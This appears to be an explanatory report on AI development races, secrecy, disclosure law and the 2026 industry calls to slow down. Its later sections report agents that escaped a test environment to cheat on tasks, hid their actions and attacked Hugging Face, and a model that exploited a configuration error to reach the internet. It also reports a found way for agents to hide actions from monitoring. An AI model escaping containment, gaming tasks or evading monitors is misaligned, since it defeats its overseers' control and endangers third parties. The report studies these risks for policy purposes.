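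In this version, hidden systems earn nothing and endanger nobody until their owner deploys them. This fits an intelligence explosion poorly, because an unreleased AI would speed up its developer's research and might escape control before outsiders knew it existed. The secret lead would then grow faster than *L*(1 − *g*), and the longest tolerable lag would probably be shorter than in the table.

One remedy is to let outsiders see internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside the companies, such as staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Each firm could gain by committing to such disclosure, because its rival would have less reason to fear being cheated.

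More openness does not always help, though. In the earlier *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a race in which each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop in time to limit the danger, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If each firm learns this only after a very long delay, neither follows soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile, so racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium.

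They then suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a fanatic that will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever, and with high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Faster news can make matters worse when trust is moderate, because it lets each firm keep going at little risk until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If both do this, neither stops early. Early stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when news travels faster still. A slow monitoring scheme could therefore be worse than having none.

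Emery-Xu and colleagues found that information about rivals usually makes a race safer, but the states in their model learn how capable a rival is and then make only one choice. Firms trying to pace development mainly need to know what a rival is doing now.

### Three labs competing for a prize

Gan's model gives less reason for hope about what one developer can achieve. In the model, takeoff is the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the three labs race, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a risk of about 6 percent if they all move at the best common pace.

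Arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75 percent of a lab's expected payoff, with 0.25 percent from getting the money sooner and 2.5 percent from a better chance of winning the prize. Because the lab bears only a third of the danger it adds, it accepts a month's delay on its own only if that would lower the total hazard over the takeoff by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. If all three labs slow down together, nobody's chance of winning changes, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 points.

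The common pace is close to a halt. The share of computing power that goes to capability research falls from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, and progress continues only because the labs keep adding chips. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the risk falls only to 47 percent. If the labs must also put a quarter of their computing power into safety, the common pace lowers the risk to 4.1 percent.

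The avoidable risk has two causes, the contest for the prize and labs ignoring the danger they impose on each other. The contest's share depends on how dangerous AI is. It is 65 percent in the baseline, where racing carries a 75 percent risk, and 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent risk, which leaves the larger share to the second cause. These shares are averages over the two orders in which the causes can be removed.

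In Gan's model, open source would remove both reasons for labs to rush. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so hurrying would not help it win the prize. Extra research by one lab would also advance all three equally, so it would speed up that lab's own arrival by less, in proportion to the share of the danger the lab bears. The labs would then choose the common pace without being told to. In practice, publication is delayed and incomplete, and foreign rivals can use it too. Gan also counts only loss of control as catastrophe, so the calculation leaves out deliberate misuse of the published findings.

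One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less. If one lab alone slows to the common pace, its two rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction the labs would get if all three slowed down. The rivals hardly respond to small slowdowns. Fudenberg and Koh's firms sustain restraint by making their own pace depend on what the others do, but these labs cannot do that. The result therefore applies to a lab that slows down unconditionally. A lab that offered to slow down for as long as its rivals did might achieve more.

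Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model each lab still gains as much from hurrying and the race does not slow. Audits could make safety research more productive, but the labs would then race faster. A 25 percent gain in productivity would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their pace, but only to 66 percent when they speed up.

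That verdict leaves out the possibility that outside auditors could tell rivals about each other's internal progress. This would shorten the lag that makes cheating attractive and could make a slowdown easier to sustain. But the Accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so it does not ensure that rivals would learn them.

All these numbers come from one author's illustrative calibration, which fails for the short takeoffs that matter most here. If racing labs would finish in less than about 13 months, no level of competition would lead them to choose the research share that Gan assumes. Going slower gives safety research more time but keeps the labs in the dangerous period longer. In a short takeoff, each month of that period is more dangerous, so delay is worth less. With baseline competition and a racing takeoff of 9 or 12 months, labs put as much into research as the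 model allows, and the risk is 77 to 79 percent. A common pace would still lower the risk to 8 to 10 percent, but the model can no longer explain the race used for comparison.

### What expecting a fast takeoff changes

People may expect a fast takeoff to bring both greater danger and a greater prize. As in the one-shot race model, these have opposite effects, because a higher hazard makes it easier for rivals to hold each other back, while a greater reward for progress makes it harder. If α and β both double in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two cutoffs also double, from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.10 and 0.30. At a hazard of 0.08, pacing was possible before the change, but now only racing is.

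Firms' incentives to slow down depend partly on how much they think a rival's progress would harm them. Suppose this harm, β, rises from 0.2 to 0.29 while the reward for a firm's own progress stays the same. The lower cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.005, because firms now gain almost nothing by advancing together, but the upper cutoff stays at 0.15. Rivals who see the contest as nearly zero-sum therefore have more to gain from a mutual slowdown, but no more reason to begin one alone. Whether they achieve a mutual slowdown depends on trust and on what they can see of each other.

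A faster takeoff makes restraint harder to sustain. The model measures speed against the fastest possible development, so if AI could advance five times as fast while safety research kept its old pace, *g* would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The cutoffs would rise to 0.09 and 0.27. They would also apply to a unit of time only a fifth as long, so the same monthly hazard would count for a fifth as much. Rivals would pace in a fast takeoff only if they believed that each month of it was far more dangerous than a month of slower progress.

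Believing that something is dangerous doesn't reliably make people careful, either. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants often took the unsafe option even when doing so could raise their risk of losing their earnings to as much as 90 percent. In a standard setting, the researchers' evolutionary model favors players who are always unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 percent. At 60 percent it favors players who start out unsafe and then respond to their rival, and at 90 percent it favors players who start out safe and then respond. But the version of the model that best fits the participants' choices has much more random behavior, so the experiment is weak evidence that rising danger would lead real rivals to cooperate.

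More fundamentally, no lead is ever decisive in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A firm that discovers it has been cheated can always punish the cheater by racing, and at intermediate hazards this threat keeps both firms honest. A developer that expects a few months' secret lead to give it control over everyone else needn't fear this punishment. Its rival, expecting the same, would risk too much by waiting for proof of cheating. Monitoring would then have to expose a secret effort before the lead became decisive, which is much harder if the takeoff lasts only months.

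A rival that has fallen behind may be especially dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a very hostile state will gamble on a risky technology if it is only somewhat behind, and that the shared danger falls if it catches up. Widening a lead is therefore not a reliable way to make a race safer, unless the gap becomes so large that the follower gives up. Making the technology safer can encourage states to use riskier versions of it, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

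A leader could instead give the follower a reason to hold back. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer. But when the rewards for coming first are high, as they would be if a fast takeoff gave the winner a decisive advantage, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow.

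## Does the prospect of a sudden takeoff justify keeping AI research secret?

A leader that shares its discoveries may calm a rival, but it may also give those discoveries to someone careless. OpenAI's founders discussed this danger within weeks of announcing the organization, and the possibility of a hard takeoff was central to their discussion.

### The emails of January 2016

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to make its work freely available. Elon Musk, its co-chair, told an interviewer that the best defense against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed Musk to object that openness would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. He linked to *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

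Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, because testing takes time. Dr. Good hopes the best researchers will join her, but if she publishes their findings, Dr. Amoral can download them and skip the testing. Alexander's argument assumes a hard takeoff and an AI that is hard to control. He accepted that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would stop anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI.

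Musk forwarded the email to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The exchange became public through the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it. Sutskever restated the argument, assuming that a hard takeoff occurs and that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. If OpenAI published everything, he reasoned, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could easily build an unsafe AI, which would then take off.

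Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup" to his argument. Sutskever took the "Open" in OpenAI's name to mean that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, which did not require the company to share the science. He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

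In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom explains why openness helps with hiring. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, so an organization that wants to hire the best has a reason to let them publish, whether or not it cares about the public good.

After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's remarks about becoming less open, and Musk's reply, to show that Musk had known of the plan. The quotation in the statement's main text leaves out his reference to a hard takeoff and stops just before his remark about recruitment.

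Sutskever didn't say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was, and Musk's one-word reply doesn't show how much of the reasoning he accepted. The plan is also hard to carry out, because a developer that means to become less open as AI gets closer must know how close AI is, and that is hardest to know in a hard takeoff. If the developer acts too late, Dr. Amoral will already have most of what he needs.

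### How secrecy could make AI safer

If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in their data and computing power, so open research makes races closer. Bostrom was especially worried that developers in a close race would lose the option of pausing. Some safety work may be possible only once the rest of the AI is complete. If that work takes six months, a developer with a one-year lead can pause to do it and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead would have to let a rival overtake it. A safe AI might also run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and only a developer with a comfortable lead could accept that. This agrees with the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

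Openness also adds competitors. Suppose each developer near the frontier has an independent 10 percent chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 27 percent with three developers and 88 percent with twenty.

Musk hoped that many AIs would keep each other in check. Bostrom doubted it, partly because developers who share code may all build AIs with the same flaw. He also described how openness could help a small group take control. Closed research favors large organizations, because each group must make every discovery itself. But if research is open, hardware is plentiful, and only one insight is needed to start an intelligence explosion, even a small group might supply it.

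But secrecy protects a careless leader as well as a careful one. A long lead gives the leader time to pause, but the leader may prefer to use that time to get further ahead. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was probably good, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities might do harm in the long run.

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly chose to release them. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, explained that theories meant to make AI controllable might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors and doesn't speed up any computation, so its discoverer could safely publish it. Probability theory can't recognize a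 cat in a picture by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind an insight would be.

His other reasons mostly concerned productivity. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas that might prove dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. They also expected to progress faster if they spent less time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders.

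Soares noted that the worry about dangerous insights matters less if AGI is near, because new theory would have little time to make AI more powerful before existing methods produced AGI. MIRI was too uncertain about when AGI would arrive to rely on this argument. So its secrecy policy doesn't follow simply from expecting AGI soon, and we can learn little from it about what a company with a powerful system should hide.

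OpenAI also predicted in its charter that it would publish less because of safety and security concerns, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision was useful at least because others could learn from the consequences. One reader, in *On MIRI's new research directions*, thought the policy made sense for research progress but was very bad for outreach and for building a field of alignment research.

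### Four things a developer can hide

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, whereas arguments about secrecy often treat a developer's work as something to publish or withhold as a whole. For a company that may be close to a takeoff, at least four aspects need separate answers.

| What the developer hides | What a rival or attacker could gain from it | What outsiders lose |
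|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The system itself, ready to run | Unrestricted experiments on the system, though supervised access can replace many of them |
| Methods | Help in building a similar system | The chance to find flaws in the methods or build on them |
| Capability levels | Knowledge of what is possible and how far behind they are | Warning, and evidence for deciding what rules to make |
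| Safety problems | Occasionally a weakness to exploit | The chance to check whether the system is safe and to look for the same problem elsewhere |

Even strong critics of secrecy want companies to guard their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, names foreign states, terrorists and competitors as possible thieves.

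Methods are a harder case because the same discovery can help both Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, and a developer can't take a method back after publishing it. Sutskever and Bostrom were mainly concerned with methods and code, and their arguments give much less reason to hide safety problems. A company might fairly withhold the exact steps for defeating a safeguard until it has fixed the fault, but it can still report that the safeguard failed.

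### Fewer people to check the work

Daniel Kokotajlo argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group he founded. He expects companies to hide their first AGI for some months while they use it to build more powerful systems, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and government intervention. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the AI could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

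Kokotajlo's argument depends on a distinction between failures that an AI lets its developers correct and failures that lead it to keep them from noticing. Developers can learn from the correctable failures, but a single hidden one could be catastrophic once the AI is more capable than they are and has wide access to their computers. He expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few hidden failures. He thinks the most likely result of secrecy is a misaligned AI that the people in charge believe is aligned.

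Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. How much that helps depends on whether the additional people notice different things. If each reviewer independently has a 1 percent chance of spotting a flaw, thirty reviewers have a 26 percent chance of finding it and three hundred have a 95 percent chance. If they all rely on one test that the AI can fool, adding reviewers doesn't help. That is a reason to let outsiders run their own experiments on the model as well as read the company's safety case, its written argument that the system is safe. Kokotajlo proposes both. He admits the same small group would still make the final decisions, but it would hear more objections first.

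Stix and colleagues add that a company's internal system may be more dangerous than the version it sells. Companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply even with harmful requests. An internal system may also be able to edit the company's code, start training runs or change the tools that monitor it. If such a system were secretly pursuing goals of its own, it could pass them on to its successors while doing the company's research. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there is little public evidence about how companies restrict their internal systems, so these are possible risks rather than findings about current practice.

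They do have evidence that companies keep systems to themselves for long periods. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. But a delay can be a precaution, and Stix and colleagues praise OpenAI for using an early version of Voice Engine, its system for imitating voices, in safety research before release. A company can be less secretive without releasing a system earlier, by telling others that the system exists and what tests have found.

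Critics of secrecy disagree about whom an AI company should tell about its research. Stix and colleagues recommend informing selected staff and the relevant government agencies, perhaps in return for help with security and energy supplies. Kokotajlo thinks this is not enough. He argues that once a president knows the secret, the White House may treat a whistleblower as a traitor, and it will hesitate to consult outside experts because each could leak. Telling only the government therefore gives the company a powerful protector rather than an outside check if officials are unwilling to challenge it.

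Kokotajlo also fears what would happen if secret development succeeded. The few people in control of an obedient, superhuman AI could use it to take over the government, or to protect themselves from prosecution for reckless decisions. Alexander had accepted this risk because he expected the government to step in if it saw a company becoming too powerful. He also thought that even a company secretly overtaking the government would be far less bad than human extinction. His choice makes sense if secrecy lowers the risk of losing control of AI. But if Kokotajlo is right, secrecy raises both that risk and the risk that people use AI to seize power.

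### Does the case for guarding weights cover capability levels?

A rival who learns a model's test scores still has to build a comparable model, while one who steals its weights does not. But the scores can help the rival by showing that such performance is possible or by persuading investors to fund an attempt.

A simple calculation shows when this help would matter. Suppose that the leader is *ℓ* months ahead and needs *c* months for safety work. If a rival steals the weights, the lead may fall almost to zero. If news of the leader's capabilities speeds the rival up by δ months, the leader can still finish the safety work without losing its lead as long as

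*ℓ* − δ ≥ *c*

If the leader needs six months for safety work and has a nine-month lead, it can publish its capabilities and still finish before its rival catches up, unless publishing helps the rival by more than three months. With a six-month lead, any help to the rival would leave too little time. With a three-month lead, the leader couldn't finish the work even in complete secrecy. Hiding capability levels therefore preserves a pause only if the lead is long enough for the safety work and disclosure would make it too short.

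Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he expected announcements of progress to make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies are doing. He cites the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. A company could likewise keep its own country's lawmakers uninformed while the rival it fears most learns about its work.

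This precedent is weaker for competition between American companies, which may not spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the United States. Competitors also gain more from a more detailed disclosure. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their best internal test scores and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. Competitors would learn little about a company's methods from the scores but more from the access, and some of the researchers might use a model's answers to train a competing one.

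Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publicity about capabilities adds to the danger when a small lead is likely to be decisive, while Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy gives rivals an incentive to cheat on a mutual slowdown. Both effects concern what rivals do when they learn of each other's progress. A developer therefore can't justify hiding its capabilities with the argument for guarding its weights, which is about theft. It has to show that rivals don't already know roughly what it can do, and that they would speed up dangerously if they did.

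### What developers must disclose

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the National Law Review, is the clearest law now in force on this subject. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set in writing, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

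The public doesn't see these summaries. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internal models from the bill's public disclosure requirements. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that the summaries and safety incident reports are both exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the law protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements. A penalty of that size is small for a company that expects to gain a decisive lead.

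*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how far SB 53 and other rules, as they stood in January 2026, apply to AI systems that companies use only internally. SB 53 requires a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but doesn't define "extensively." Regulators receive summaries instead of the underlying test results, and the law gives them no independent way to check those summaries. The law also lets each company decide which changes to a model are large enough to require a new disclosure, so a model might change every day after its assessment without any single change requiring one.

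The reporting schedule works better for slow progress than for fast progress. A takeoff lasting two months could begin just after one quarterly summary and end before the next. A safety incident would trigger a separate report, but a rapid rise in capability that caused no incident would not.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules on internal use. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and makes large developers register with the state. Officials will learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which systems those companies have. Unlike SB 53, the act doesn't protect whistleblowers.

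The European Union's AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this probably covers most general-purpose models that companies use internally, but nobody has tested that reading yet. The accompanying Code of Practice tells companies that sign it to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. But they owe regulators a detailed report on the model's capabilities and test results only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures.

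Under these laws, developers can keep their weights and most of their methods secret. Officials get some information about safety problems, but companies don't have to tell the public how capable an unreleased model is.

Companies disclose some information voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of their research AI does, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has announced a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Outsiders can use such statements to judge roughly how far automation has gone, but not to learn how an unreleased model could be misused or whether it has tried to avoid oversight. A company can also stop publishing the figures at any time, including when they start to rise steeply. Kokotajlo proposes that companies promise in advance to publish their internal results once their systems reach certain scores, and that governments turn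 those promises into reporting rules.

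## Has fear of a fast takeoff made AI companies race or slow down?

OpenAI's founders set out to build AI despite the prospect of a hard takeoff, because they thought that someone would build it anyway and that it mattered who did so first. Over the following decade, other people with similar fears founded more companies. Two of these companies slowed down for a time in 2026, though it is unclear how much the fear of a takeoff contributed.

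### From DeepMind to Anthropic

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, traces the chain back to DeepMind. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to the institute that became MIRI and met the company's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the movement around Yudkowsky, also invested early. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

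A year later Sam Altman wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes this email alongside one from 2016, in which Musk said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

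OpenAI (2024), *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, includes more of the founders' emails. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of building a true "deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He added that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". An AI developer that follows this rule wastes some effort, as any business would, but it may also drop precautions it had time to keep.

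Sutskever wrote in a July 2017 email that in as little as four years a single overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He argued that OpenAI therefore needed the best results every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which did not happen.

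The phrase "AGI dictatorship" comes from that September, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that they shared his fear of Demis Hassabis creating one. For the same reason, they refused to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Such a dictatorship is possible only if the first AGI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Musk left in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

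OpenAI's founders feared a disaster but still wanted the company to grow. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote in January 2018, and he ruled out destroying the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". In the same email he proposed custom chips, a massive data center, and a staff that would grow from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

OpenAI published selected emails to discredit Musk during his lawsuit, so they are much better evidence about the fight over control than about the founders' other motives, such as scientific ambition or money.

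Anthropic also began with a disagreement. According to Lawfare, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. He and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, had joined OpenAI's board.

### Would AI have advanced as quickly without them?

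Landau-Taylor argues that nobody has accelerated AI more than the people who warned against it. They spread the belief that superintelligent AI was possible and would be immensely powerful, which inspired entrepreneurs to try to build it. They also supplied money and staff. From 2015, leaders of the effective altruism movement invited AI companies to recruit at its conferences, and by his account leading figures did not publicly criticize the companies until 2022.

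Landau-Taylor says the danger was obvious beforehand. In 2013, he asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might inspire people to speed up the research. He recalls that both found this plausible and that neither argued the benefits would outweigh the harm. His memory is the only evidence for this story, but the emails confirm that fear of a rival's AI helped to create OpenAI.

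That does not settle whether AI would have come later without these people. Until early 2018, the field would probably have advanced about as fast without OpenAI. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI) and Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. In January 2018 Brockman listed ten advances that he considered the main ones of the previous five years. One was OpenAI's, a program that played the video game Dota. Three were DeepMind's, and the others came from Google, Facebook, Nvidia and graduate students.

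However, the comparison ends too early to settle the matter. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google then hurried to release its own chatbot. Google already had the research but had a search business to protect, so it might have waited longer without OpenAI. OpenAI may have brought the commercial race forward by some years, even if it had little effect on the science that made the race possible.

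Landau-Taylor's own account leaves it unclear how much fear affects the pace today. In 2013 he imagined safety researchers racing against a foreign project. Instead, he writes, American companies competed for profit. Once chatbots proved profitable, other investors would have entered the market even if they had never read any warnings. Fear mattered most in the early years, when it attracted money and talented people to companies that had nothing to sell.

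The effect on the number of competitors is easier to see. Google and Meta would have developed AI anyway, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had founders who feared AI or someone else's control of it. In most of the race models, more competitors mean fewer precautions. A defender of these companies could point to the safety research they have published and the practices others have copied from them. Landau-Taylor does not weigh those benefits, and nobody knows how careful Google would have been with fewer rivals.

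### Why a careful developer might want to lead

Lawfare quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it builds a technology it considers dangerous. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Altman made a similar argument in 2015, though about Google rather than less careful developers in general. OpenAI's founders used it to justify competing with DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders could use it to justify competing with OpenAI. The argument gives no reason to stop adding competitors, because anyone who considers themselves more careful than the current leaders can use it again.

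The argument also needs an account of how the careful developer makes its rivals safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company publishes its safety methods and others adopt them. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

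Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its care. He also points out that Amodei concedes a company in second place can still influence the others, though less. The case for leading therefore depends on how much influence a company would lose by dropping back, compared with how much that would slow the whole field. Amodei's hiring stories suggest that the influence is real but don't show how large it is.

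A company that believes it must stay at the front will find it hard to keep a promise to pause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, used to include a promise to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

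Anthropic's case follows from its reason for existing. It holds that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the same AI arrives anyway, and the careful developer has less say in how. In November Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would find out that it could not.

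Critics say the change shows that companies keep voluntary pledges only until doing so hurts them. Transformer headlined its report on the new policy *The end of voluntary pauses*. The promise also lapses in a close race, which is the worst time for it to lapse. If every developer made the same exception, such a race would release all of them from their promises at once.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposed a narrower exception. A developer would commit to advancing only as fast as it safely could, unless that would put it behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". Two equally careful companies could not both use this exception. A developer could also promise to pause for as long as its rivals did, which is closer to what sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Unlike a promise that depends on having a long lead, this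 would give rivals a reason to slow down.

### The calls to slow down

Anthropic's leaders warned about self-improving AI before any serious accident. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said AI able to develop its own successor might arrive sooner than most institutions were prepared for. The same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

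In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had broken out of a closed environment to cheat on the tasks OpenAI had given them, and they hid what they were doing, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

The same month, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes an interpretation of "pacing" by Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compares pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000, at least unless the driver can turn the engine off. On this reading, people could sign the letter and still want AI to keep improving at its present rate.

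Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Anthropic, which had found less severe incidents among its own models, announced on 31 August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He said two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

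He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Current models can do both, so he expected an extra year or two of research on them to greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a system of checkpoints he favored, in which a company would need evidence of specific safety properties before further developing or deploying a model that reached a set level of capability.

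Within 24 hours the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI work and xAI had expressed agreement, but not all to the same thing. Altman promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but he also thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would not slow an intelligence explosion, because it would happen inside the companies.

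Governments were less receptive. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The six companies that signed the White House Accord of 29 September promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, much as in Amodei's first step, but did not accept any limit on speed, which was the purpose of his second step.

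### What had changed by December

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has only partly kept its promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. By 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs approval to publish.

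Even with this limited access, outsiders have learned something about the pace of progress. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Rivals would need this kind of information to check whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company used teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, blocked internet access, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had separately found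 a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

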